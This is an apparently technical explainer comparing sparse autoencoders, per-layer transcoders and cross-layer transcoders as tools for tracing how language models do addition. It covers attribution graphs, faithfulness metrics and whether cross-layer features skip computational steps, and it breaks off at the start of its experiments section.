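# Sparse autoencoders, per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders compared on arithmetic circuits

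## The three dictionaries and how each yields a circuit

Sparse autoencoders, per-layer transcoders and cross-layer transcoders are auxiliary networks that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to work out how the model reaches its answers. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to describe a trained neural network as a set of small, understandable steps. All three are *sparse dictionaries*, meaning that each turns a dense list of numbers inside the model into a short list of active *features*. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as "this number ends in 6". Researchers can then trace which features influenced which others on the way to an answer, and the resulting diagram is called a *circuit*.

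Addition is a convenient test for these methods because a researcher can run every two-digit problem through the model and record which ones activate each feature. The three dictionaries can give circuits of different size, depth and faithfulness for the same sum. Cross-layer transcoders tend to give shorter circuits than per-layer ones, but researchers disagree about whether this comes from removing duplication or from leaving out steps that the model takes. No known study trains all three on one model and compares them on arithmetic, so the evidence comes from comparisons of two dictionaries at a time, from toy models, and partly from tasks without numbers.

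### Transformers, neurons and superposition

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers, symbols) and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write what happens to one token in layer $l$ as two additions:

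$$x_{\text{mid}}^{l} = x_{\text{pre}}^{l} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{l,h}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{l+1} = x_{\text{mid}}^{l} + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_{\text{mid}}^{l})$$

The running total is the *residual stream*. At any depth, this vector is exactly the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier components. Each layer first adds the outputs of its attention heads, the only components that carry information from one token to another. It then adds the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to get the values of its *neurons*, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the residual stream. In a prompt such as "36+59=", attention has to bring information about both operands to the "=" token, where the MLP layers can combine it. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into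 a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token.

Neurons are hard to use as the parts of an explanation because many are *polysemantic*, meaning that they fire for several unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further feature must overlap with others, and a readout along one direction picks up interference from the features that overlap with it. The interference is tolerable if features are rarely active. In Shi and colleagues' example, two features share a single dimension. As these features become active less often, a decoder with a simple nonlinearity recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear decoder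 leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, when the feature directions are perpendicular to one another but do not line up with the neurons.

The case against neurons is weaker than it seemed when researchers first built these dictionaries. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open-source transcoders and found many features whose encoder and decoder both nearly match those of a single neuron. These features account for around half of all feature activity in late layers but little of it in early layers. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but were polysemantic over the wider range of activations. Transcoder features were clearly better at detecting very specific patterns. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching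 transcoder feature fired on the phrase itself 75.6% of the time, while the best-matching neuron almost never did. This specificity may matter for arithmetic, where a useful feature might respond when one operand ends in 6 and the other ends in 9.

### What each dictionary reads and rebuilds

One formula covers most of the family. In the notation of Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source library for finding circuits, a dictionary takes in an activation vector $h$ and produces an estimate of some target vector $h'$:

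$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h}' = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The entries of $z$ are the feature activations. There are many more of them than entries in $h$, often at least 32 times as many. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines when it fires, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which determines what it contributes when it fires. The function $f$ sets most activations to zero. Common choices are ReLU, which zeroes negative values; JumpReLU, which zeroes everything below a learned threshold; and TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest values.

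A **sparse autoencoder (SAE)** has $h' = h$. It rebuilds an activation from itself, and so gives a list of what is present at one point in the model. A **per-layer transcoder (PLT)** takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output, so that it can stand in for the layer. Dunefsky and colleagues trained theirs to minimise

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda_1\|z(x)\|_1$$

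where TC is the transcoder's output, the first term measures error and the second charges for feature activity. Put the original input $x$ in place of $\text{MLP}(x)$ and the same expression trains an SAE. The change of target is small on paper, but it decides what the dictionary describes: an SAE decomposes a state, a PLT the computation between two states.

The **cross-layer transcoder (CLT)** grew out of a concern that per-layer dictionaries duplicate features. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) considered a hypothetical model in which two features are present by some layer, two later MLP layers combine them into a third, and all three then persist in the residual stream. Separate SAEs at each layer would list 13 features, most of them repeats, while an ideal cross-layer dictionary would list three. The example also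 illustrates *cross-layer superposition*, because the two MLP layers compute the third feature jointly and in parallel, with no intermediate step between them. In a *multi-step circuit*, by contrast, a later layer transforms an earlier layer's output. Lindsey and colleagues cautioned that the causal structure of a cross-layer dictionary probably differs from that of the underlying model.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, turned the idea into a working method at the AI company Anthropic. Write $x^\ell$ for the residual stream that a CLT reads at layer $\ell$, and $y^\ell$ for the output of that layer's MLP. The encoder reads one layer only:

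$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell)$$

The decoder adds up contributions from the features of that layer and of all earlier layers:

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

A feature that fires in layer 3 of a 20-layer model therefore has 18 decoder vectors, one for each MLP output from layer 3 to layer 20, but just one activation, fixed in layer 3. Researchers train all the layers together on the sum of two losses:

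$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell}\|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i}\tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^\ell\right)$$

Here $i$ runs over the features of a layer, $\lambda$ and $c$ are settings that the researcher chooses, and $\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|$ is the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one long vector. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the penalty adds roughly $\lambda$ for each clearly active feature. One feature that writes to four layers adds at most $\lambda$, while four features in four layers that together produce the same output add up to $4\lambda$. The penalty therefore pushes training towards the single feature, whether the model itself computed the result once or in four stages.

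The PLT is the case in which every feature has one decoder. Set $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}$ to zero whenever $\ell'$ differs from $\ell$, and the sum collapses to

$$\hat{y}^\ell = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell\to\ell}\,a^\ell$$

which is, apart from a constant bias, the form that Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, set beside the cross-layer one. The losses then split into separate problems, one per layer. Any function that a set of PLTs can represent is therefore open to a CLT with the same number of features, though a CLT in training may settle on something else. The extra freedom is expensive. A model with 36 layers needs 36 decoder matrices for its PLTs and 666 for a CLT.

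| | SAE | PLT | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | an activation | one MLP layer's input | one MLP layer's input |
| Rebuilds | the same activation | that layer's output | the outputs of that layer and all later ones |
| Decoder vectors per feature | one | one | one for each layer it writes to |
| Can replace the MLP layers | no | yes | yes |

### From a dictionary to an attribution graph

A *replacement model* is the original model with each MLP output replaced by the trained transcoders' estimate. It runs on any text, but small errors in early layers alter the inputs to later layers, and the errors accumulate. Even with the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model matched the original's top prediction on only half of their test prompts.

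To study one prompt closely, researchers therefore use a *local replacement model*, which they build in three steps. First, they replace the MLP layers with the transcoders, as before. Second, they run the original model on the prompt and treat two sets of values from that run as constants: the attention patterns, which record how strongly each attention head attended to each token, and the denominators in layer normalisation, the operation that rescales the residual stream before it enters a component. Third, at every layer and token position, they add back the exact difference between the true MLP output and the transcoders' estimate, $y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$.

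The local model now matches the original perfectly on that one prompt. Because it was built to match, this is no evidence that the two work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. Researchers separately test the circuit's *mechanistic faithfulness*, meaning how well it shows the steps the model actually takes, by changing features and observing the effects.

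Freezing makes everything between one feature and the next linear, leaving the threshold inside each feature as the only nonlinearity. An *attribution graph* represents this structure with four kinds of node: the embeddings of the input tokens, the active features, the errors, and the output logits. An *error node* stands for the part of an MLP output that the dictionary did not reconstruct. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing backward stops there.

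The weight of an edge from a source feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ to a target feature $t$ in layer $\ell_t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $J$ is the linear map that carries a vector through the frozen model, by way of residual connections and attention heads, from the source's position to the target's. In words: take what the source writes at each layer, carry it forward, and measure how well it lines up with what the target responds to. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its value before the threshold.

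Suppose a CLT feature has activation 2, and its decoders at three successive layers align with the target's encoder by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The edge is then 2 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 2, so a single cross-layer edge can combine contributions from several layers. For a PLT the sum has only one term, which is the form *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses for Gemma 3 4B. With the same first decoder, the direct edge would be 2 × 0.5 = 1, and any contribution from the later layers would have to pass through additional nodes.

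In practice, edges are computed backwards from the target node. For PLTs, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe a method in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that places the target's encoder vector at the point where the target reads, runs one backward pass through the frozen model, and compares the resulting gradient with what each earlier node writes. One pass gives every edge into that target. Their graphs start from the most likely output tokens and cover at most the 7,500 most influential features. Building a graph takes from a few seconds to a minute or two, depending on model size.

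SAEs fit this procedure less well because the original MLP stays in place between one SAE and the next. An edge between two SAE features therefore passes through the MLP's neurons, and its weight depends on the input. Hanna and colleagues describe two workarounds. The first sets each active feature to zero in turn and records the effect, which requires a full run of the model for every feature. The second estimates the effects from gradients, which is faster but less accurate.

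A raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, far too many to read, so the last step is pruning. The algorithm scores each node by its total influence on the output along all paths, then keeps the smallest set of top nodes that together account for 80% of the influence. It then prunes the remaining edges in the same way, with a threshold of 98%. With these settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about five-hundredfold. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and they affect comparisons of graph size. For one prompt about an acronym, lowering the node threshold from 95% to 80% shrank the graph from 236 nodes to 55. Researchers usually then group similar features by hand into *supernodes*, and the diagrams in published papers show these groups.

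Because attention is frozen, graphs of this kind do not explain why an attention head attends to a particular token. In "36+59=", an edge from a feature on the token "36" to a feature on the "=" token shows that information about the first operand moved there, but not why a head at "=" attended to "36". For some tasks, that is the most important part to explain. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature on the tokens after "(B)", but left out how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring features and circuits, now offers graphs that also trace the query and key computations that produce attention patterns.

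### Measuring a dictionary and its graph

**L0**, a measure of the dictionary itself, is the average number of features active per token. It means little unless the reader knows whether the count is per layer or for the whole model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows its CLT 360 active features per token in total, which averages 10 per layer over the model's 36 layers. A total count favours CLTs because a CLT feature that writes to ten layers counts once, while PLTs may need a separate active feature in each of the ten.

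**Reconstruction error** is usually the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU}^\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y^\ell - \bar{y}^\ell\|^2}$$

with $\bar{y}^\ell$ the average output of the layer. Zero is a perfect rebuild, and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. A low FVU does not guarantee that the model still behaves the same. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons of each MLP layer, corrected the result with a trained linear map, and got predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders gave, even though the FVU was much higher.

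The other three measures describe the graph, and all of them start from the same table of normalised edges. Take the absolute value of every edge, then divide by the total coming into the target, so that the inputs of each node sum to 1. Call this matrix $\hat{A}$, with $\hat{A}_{v,u}$ the share of node $v$'s input that comes from node $u$. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and the matrix

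$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I-\hat{A})^{-1} - I$$

adds up the strengths of all paths between any two nodes. Absolute values discard the sign, so a feature that suppresses the answer counts for as much as one that promotes it.

- The **replacement score** is the influence on the output that one can trace back to the input tokens through features alone: $\sum_{e} B_{t,e}$, where $t$ is the output and $e$ runs over the token embeddings. The remainder starts at error nodes.
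- The **completeness score** is more lenient. For each feature, and for the output, take the share $f_v$ of its input that comes from nodes other than errors, then average these shares with each node weighted by its influence on the output: $\sum_v B_{t,v} f_v \,/\, \sum_v B_{t,v}$. The output itself has weight 1.
- **Path length** is the number of edges on the way from an input token to the output, averaged over paths in proportion to their strength.

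A made-up graph with five nodes shows how they behave. A small model has to name the number after 7. The graph's nodes are the input token "7", feature A in the first MLP layer, feature B in the second, an error node for the first layer, and the output "8".

| Target | Raw incoming edges | Normalised shares |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | token 4 | token 1.0 |
| Feature B | A 4, error 1 | A 0.8, error 0.2 |
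| Output | B 6, A 2, error −2 | B 0.6, A 0.2, error 0.2 |

Two paths lead from the token to the output. The path through A alone has strength 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.2, and the path through A and then B has strength 1.0 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The replacement score is their sum, 0.68. The error node contributes the other 0.32, with 0.2 going directly to the output and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 going through B.

The completeness score is a weighted average of the error-free shares, which are 1.0 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.8 for the output. The weights are 0.68, 0.6 and 1, so the score is (0.68 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.8) / (0.68 + 0.6 + 1) = 1.96 / 2.28, or about 0.86. This is higher than the replacement score because completeness counts B as mostly explained, whereas the replacement score discounts the path through B for the error that enters there. The average path length is (0.2 × 2 + 0.48 × 3) / 0.68, or about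 2.7 edges.

A single cross-layer feature, C, can replace A and B. It reads the token in the first layer and writes to both MLP outputs exactly what A and B wrote. Its edge to the output is 6 + 2 = 8, and the error's edge is still −2, so their shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The replacement score rises from 0.68 to 0.80, completeness rises from 0.86 to 0.89, and the path length falls to 2. The MLP outputs are no closer to the original than before, and the scores improve only because the error has one fewer place to enter.

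Whether the new graph is also a better explanation depends on what B was, which doesn't affect any of the three scores. If B was a second copy of "there is a 7", the merger only removed a duplicate. But if B was the feature for "8", which the second layer computed from A, the merger removed the step that did the arithmetic.

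## What the architectures can and cannot represent when numbers are added

The model combines two operands mostly in its MLP layers. SAEs leave these layers in place and transcoders replace them, so the choice of dictionary affects what an edge in an addition circuit means and which features can appear after a single step.

### Why SAE edges depend on the input

Consider an MLP neuron that responds to a 6 combined with a 9. Let $u$ be the activation of an SAE feature for "the first operand ends in 6", and $v$ that of a feature for "the second operand ends in 9", each either 0 or 1. The neuron computes

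$$y = \text{ReLU}(u + v - 1.5)$$

and its output feeds a later SAE feature, "the sum ends in 5", with a weight of 1.

On 36+59, both features are active and the neuron outputs 0.5. A small increase in $u$ raises the output by the same amount, so the edge from "ends in 6" to "the sum ends in 5" has a weight of 1. On 36+52, $v$ is 0 and the neuron is off, so a small change in $u$ has no effect and the same edge has a weight of 0. Averaging the weight over the ten possible last digits of the second operand gives 0.1, which is not the correct weight for any of them.

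Dunefsky and colleagues write the general case with the chain rule. If $z$ is the activation of the earlier SAE feature, $z'$ that of the later one and $y$ the activation of the MLP between them, the edge is

$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

The last factor depends on which neurons are active, and therefore on the rest of the prompt. SAE features typically spread over many neurons, so in practice an edge is a sum of many terms, each switched on or off by a neuron.

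One can still build useful circuits this way by approximating the edges. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. They compared pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". The *indirect effect* of a node $a$ is the change in some measure $m$ of the model's output when $a$ takes the value it has on the second prompt while the input stays the same:

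$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Instead of running the model once for every node, *attribution patching* estimates the effect by multiplying the gradient by the size of the change:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \nabla_a m\,\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all nodes at once. It can be wrong where a neuron switches on or off. In the example, changing $u$ from 1 to 0 on 36+59 lowers the neuron's output from 0.5 to 0, so the true effect is −0.5. The gradient estimate is −1 because it extends the slope of 1 past the point where the neuron switches off.

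*Integrated gradients*, which takes more compute, averages the slope at several points between the two values. The neuron is on for half of the interval, so the average slope is 0.5 and the estimate is −0.5, which is correct. Marks and colleagues used ten points. They found that attribution patching was accurate for most SAE features but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients was much more accurate.

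For an edge from node $s$ to node $t$, they multiply two gradients:

$$\nabla_t m\;\nabla_s t\;(s_{\text{patch}} - s_{\text{clean}})$$

If part of the effect of $s$ on $t$ also passes through a third node in the graph, the method subtracts that part to avoid counting it twice. On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. So the approximation is workable, at least for grammar in a small model. But each edge is computed from particular prompts and may be quite different on others.

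Transcoders avoid the problem by putting the threshold inside a feature. Suppose a transcoder feature replaces the neuron. Its value before the threshold is $u + v - 1.5$, and its incoming edges have a weight of 1 on both 36+59 and 36+52. The prompts now differ in whether the feature fires, so the edge needs no gradient approximation through the MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues show that, for two transcoder features at the same token, the product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector is fixed, and only the source's activation depends on the prompt. Edges through attention heads also depend on the attention pattern, which stays frozen. Each edge is exact for the replacement model, though the transcoder only approximates the original MLP.

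Fixed weights can be used to study what drives a feature across all inputs, but many of these weights are irrelevant in practice. Millions of features share one residual stream, so two features that never fire together can still have a large weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues measured how often connected features fired together in about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that never fired together. Restricting the analysis to features that are active on addition problems removes much of this interference.

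### The parallelogram constraint

A transcoder feature has a single threshold, which limits what it can detect. Suppose that attention has brought information about both operands to the "=" token, and that no earlier layer has combined them. The residual stream then contains one vector that depends on the first operand $x$, another that depends on the second operand $y$, and a constant part. The feature's encoder takes a linear reading of their sum, so its value before the threshold is

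$$h(x, y) = \alpha(x) + \beta(y) + c$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can be any functions, including ones like "1 if the last digit is 6, otherwise 0". Now take the four problems 1+4, 2+3, 1+3 and 2+4. Whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are,

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = \alpha(1) + \alpha(2) + \beta(3) + \beta(4) + 2c = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If the feature fires on both 1+4 and 2+3, both terms on the left exceed the feature's threshold $\theta$, so their sum exceeds $2\theta$. The right side is equal, so at least one of its terms must also exceed $\theta$. The feature therefore also fires on 1+3 or 2+4, and cannot be a general "sum is 5" feature. Ameisen and colleagues call this the *parallelogram constraint*. The equality is exact only if the attention weights and normalisation denominators are the same for all four problems, which is an idealisation.

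Features can still represent some properties of a sum in one step. For example, a feature can fire when the sum is above 50, with $\alpha(x) = x$ and $\beta(y) = y$. But a one-step feature can't fire only when the sum is about 50, because if it fires on 10+40 and 40+10, it must also fire on 10+10 or 40+40. One step is also enough for *lookup-table features*, which detect combinations of particular operands, such as a first operand ending in 6 and a second ending in 9.

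The constraint also means that a clean solution needs 100 lookup-table features, one for each ordered pair of last digits. Ten of these pairs, such as 1+4 and 6+9, give a sum ending in 5. Any two of the ten differ in both digits, and swapping their second digits always gives sums that don't end in 5. A one-step feature that fires only for sums ending in 5 can therefore cover just one pair. Even 6+9 and 9+6 need separate features, since a feature that fired on both would also fire on 6+6 or 9+9. The same is true for the other nine possible last digits. A dictionary could use fewer features if some misfired and others cancelled the errors, but those features would be harder to interpret.

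The limit restricts when a feature fires, not what it writes. Ten lookup-table features can write vectors that activate a single feature in the next layer whenever the sum ends in 5, whichever operands produced it. This next-layer feature is a *sum feature*, and computing it takes two steps. Ameisen and colleagues interpret the lookup-table features they found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, as this kind of intermediate step.

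The constraint applies to PLTs, CLTs and the model's own neurons, but not to an SAE placed after the MLP, because its encoder receives what the MLP has already computed. An SAE circuit can therefore go directly from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "the sum ends in 5". The neurons between the two SAEs still perform the lookup, which is why the edge in the earlier example had a weight of 1 on one prompt and 0 on another.

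### The ones digit of 6+9, drawn three ways

A hypothetical model with four MLP layers computes the last digit of a sum as follows. The first layer writes a different vector for each pair of digits. The second reads these vectors and writes the same "ends in 5" vector for all ten pairs whose sum ends in 5. The third and fourth layers write this vector again to strengthen it. The output then reads it and produces "5". For simplicity, we assume that the transcoders reconstruct everything exactly, so there are no error nodes and the replacement score is 1.

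In the per-layer transcoder (PLT) graph, the lookup-table feature "6 and 9" fires in layer 1, and a copy of the sum feature "ends in 5" fires in each of layers 2, 3 and 4. The two digits feed the lookup-table feature, which feeds the first copy of the sum feature. Each copy feeds every later copy and the output.

The CLT graph that keeps all its steps has the same lookup-table feature but only one sum feature. The sum feature fires in layer 2 and writes to the MLP outputs of layers 2, 3 and 4.

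The collapsed CLT graph has no sum feature. The lookup-table feature fires in layer 1 and has four decoder vectors. The first writes the "6 and 9" vector to layer 1's output, as before, and the other three write the "ends in 5" vector directly to the outputs of layers 2, 3 and 4.

| | PLT | CLT, steps intact | CLT, collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the prompt 6+9* | | | |
| Active features | 4 | 2 | 1 |
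| Nodes, with the two digits and the output | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Edges | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Longest path, in edges | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Decoder vectors in use | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| *For all 100 pairs of digits* | | | |
| Features | 130 | 110 | 100 |
| Decoder vectors in use | 130 | 130 | 400 |
| Decoder vectors stored | 130 | 430 | 400 |

On a single prompt, the collapsed graph is the smallest by every measure a researcher would see. Across the whole task, however, it uses 400 decoder vectors, compared with 130 in the other two versions. In those versions, each of the ten sum features holds one "ends in 5" (or "ends in 6", and so on) vector per layer, and all ten pairs share it. In the collapsed version, every lookup-table feature needs its own copy.

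The collapsed graph also gives the wrong prediction if someone erases the "6 and 9" vector between layers 1 and 2. The real model can no longer compute "ends in 5", as the graph with its steps intact predicts. In the collapsed graph, the feature has already fired in layer 1, so its contributions to later layers stay the same.

However, if layer 1 itself wrote "ends in 5", a single lookup-table feature that writes to all four layers would describe the model accurately. The active features and graph edges would look the same in both cases.

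### Why training favours the collapsed version

The reconstruction loss is zero for all three versions, so the sparsity penalty decides between them. Suppose one feature has $N$ decoder vectors, each of length $d$. Joined into a single long vector, they have length

$$\sqrt{d^2 + \cdots + d^2} = \sqrt{N}\,d$$

If the penalty were proportional to activation times length, it would be $\sqrt{N}$ times as large for this feature as for a feature with one decoder, and $N$ times as large for $N$ separate features. For four layers, the factors are 2 and 4.

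The tanh in the CLT penalty widens the gap. At an activation where a feature with one decoder has a penalty of $\tanh(2)$, or 0.96, the same feature with four equal decoders has a penalty of $\tanh(4)$, or 0.999. The penalty is designed to saturate so that it is closer to a count of active features. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) found that an ordinary linear penalty gave messier transcoders with duplicate features.

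With the same numbers, the penalties for 6+9 are about $3.9\lambda$ for the PLT, $2.0\lambda$ for the CLT with its steps intact, and $1.0\lambda$ for the collapsed CLT. Merging the three copies of the sum feature saves $1.9\lambda$, and removing the feature saves almost $1.0\lambda$ more. The loss does not distinguish between these savings, although the first removes repetition and the second removes a step of the calculation.

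*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) makes this argument about sparsity penalties in general, and uses a small Boolean model whose true circuit is known to show a multi-step circuit being rewritten.

Other penalties would change the incentive. In their work on cross-layer dictionaries, Lindsey and colleagues added up the lengths of a feature's decoder vectors instead of joining the vectors and taking the length of the result. Under that rule, and without the tanh, all three versions of 6+9 receive the same penalty because each uses four decoder vectors. This removes the incentive to skip a step, but also the incentive to merge copies, which was the reason for using a cross-layer dictionary. They note that the joined version gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features in the whole model.

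TopK dictionaries have no such penalty, but they create a similar incentive because a feature counts only once towards the limit, however many layers it writes to. Zhuo and colleagues select active features by ranking them on their activation multiplied by the norm of their joined decoder vector, so writing to more layers also improves a feature's rank.

The distribution of features in Zhuo and colleagues' CLT fits this account. They trained it on the activations of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open 36-layer model. The middle layers received the most features per token, as expected, because they are the hardest to reconstruct. But layer 3 received nearly as many (13.8) despite being easy to reconstruct, and layer 36 received only 0.9. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to early features being able to write to later layers with little extra penalty. The pattern was measured on ordinary text, and it would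 appear whether the early features had replaced repetitions or real steps.

Olah points out that transcoders replace a model one step at a time. Each must produce the correct intermediate result after a single nonlinearity, so its method can differ little from the model's. He compares this to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step. A CLT is less constrained. It must also match every MLP output, but it can compute layer 4's output from what was present in layer 1, with just one nonlinearity in between.

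Pressure for sparsity can produce a lookup table even in a PLT, which imitates only a single layer. In Olah's toy model, a transcoder was trained to imitate a layer that computes absolute values, with one data point repeated many times in the training data. The transcoder developed a feature for that data point, which the original layer did not have, because handling the point with a single feature was sparser. A cross-layer dictionary can extend this kind of lookup over several layers.

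### When one feature for many layers is the right description

One good reason to merge features across layers is cross-layer superposition, which Lindsey and colleagues think arises naturally when a model has more layers than a calculation has steps. A graph that puts such layers in sequence is misleading because they work in parallel.

The growth of the residual stream is another reason. In many models, including the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, the length of the residual stream vector increases exponentially from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues observed the same in their 18-layer research model. This is possibly because a model cannot easily delete old information and instead outweighs it by writing new information at a larger scale. Each component reads a normalised version of the stream, so anything written only once becomes weaker with depth.

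Suppose the length of the residual stream vector grows by 5% per layer. After 20 layers it is about 2.7 times as long, and a vector written only at the start has 38% of its original share. If "ends in 5" is still needed at that depth, the layers in between have to write it again, as layers 3 and 4 do in the worked example. This is called *amplification*. A CLT can represent all of these writes with one feature.

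Merging also makes the graph easier to trace. Suppose seven successive layers repeat a feature, and each layer's PLT has a 90% chance of learning it. If these chances are independent, all seven copies are present less than half the time. A missing copy may break the path back to the input, a problem that a single CLT feature avoids.

Ameisen and colleagues give a non-arithmetic example in which merging shortens a path but also removes an interaction between features. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph had a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT replaced with features in layer 1. The PLT graph also showed the Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other over several layers, but this interaction was missing from the CLT graph. Ameisen and colleagues write that the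 CLT is unfaithful here if the original model also works this way.

It is hard to tell repetition from a new step by looking at decoder vectors. Lindsey and colleagues found that most cross-layer features change direction substantially as they pass through a model, and they suggest that MLP layers often relay a feature along a different axis without otherwise transforming it. A collapsed lookup-table feature, which writes "6 and 9" in one layer and "ends in 5" in the next, could show a similar change in direction.

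Comparing when features fire is more informative. The three copies of "ends in 5" in the PLT graph fire on exactly the same problems, so one feature can stand for all of them. "6 and 9" fires on only a tenth of those problems, which suggests that some computation took place between it and the sum feature. The comparison requires a dictionary that still contains both features. It can also miss a step that always turns one particular input into one particular output, since the features before and after it would fire together.

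### Four tests of simplification

A cross-layer dictionary could simplify an arithmetic circuit or move its complexity somewhere the graph does not show. The worked example suggests four tests, and a dictionary can pass some but fail others.

Both CLT versions need fewer nodes for a single prompt at the same replacement score, with five and four nodes compared with seven. The comparison must hold the score fixed because a dictionary can always produce a smaller graph by leaving more to the error nodes. Merging features can also raise the score, so a fair comparison should report reconstruction error too.

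For the ones digit, even the collapsed CLT passes the test that the number of features must not rise over the whole task. It uses 100 features against 130, because the model needed the 100 lookup-table features anyway. A dictionary that collapses the entire sum would fail. Under the parallelogram constraint, a one-step feature that fires only when the total is 95 can cover only one of the 96 ordered pairs of operands that add up to 95. Covering all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 would therefore require 10,000 features, while a circuit that combines "ends in 5" with a rough estimate of the total could use far fewer. Only one of the 10,000 features would be active on any one prompt, so the graph would look extremely simple. The size of the dictionary would discourage this solution, but the sparsity penalty would not, because it applies only to active features.

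A circuit should preserve the model's intermediate steps. If the model computes "ends in 5" from several different pairs of digits and then uses the result, the circuit should contain a feature that fires for all of those pairs, and suppressing it should change the answer. The collapsed CLT fails this test. Olah's distinction between two concerns about transcoders helps explain why this failure matters more than the others. A lack of simplicity makes a model harder to understand, but what one learns is still true, whereas a lack of mechanistic faithfulness means the explanation may be wrong.

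A comparison should check whether complexity has moved from the graph into the parameters. A CLT needs many more decoder matrices than a set of PLTs with the same number of features, so the PLTs should be allowed more features, up to the same number of parameters or the same training compute. The number of decoder vectors in use also matters. The CLT with its steps intact stores 430 but uses only 130, and the rest take up memory without making the calculation harder to follow. The collapsed CLT uses all 400. Its graph no longer has a node where 6+9 and 8+7 meet, so a researcher would have to compare the decoder vectors of two separate features to find out that both problems lead to the same last digit.

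## Experiments on whether cross-layer features skip intermediate steps

A transcoder trained with a penalty that favours skipping a step may not actually skip it. Testing this requires a model whose steps are already known. Georg Lange and colleagues built one by hand for *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* and trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on it. They then looked for signs of skipping in two open language models, GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B.

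### A two-step circuit built by hand

The network takes four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either 1 (true) or −1 (false), and computes

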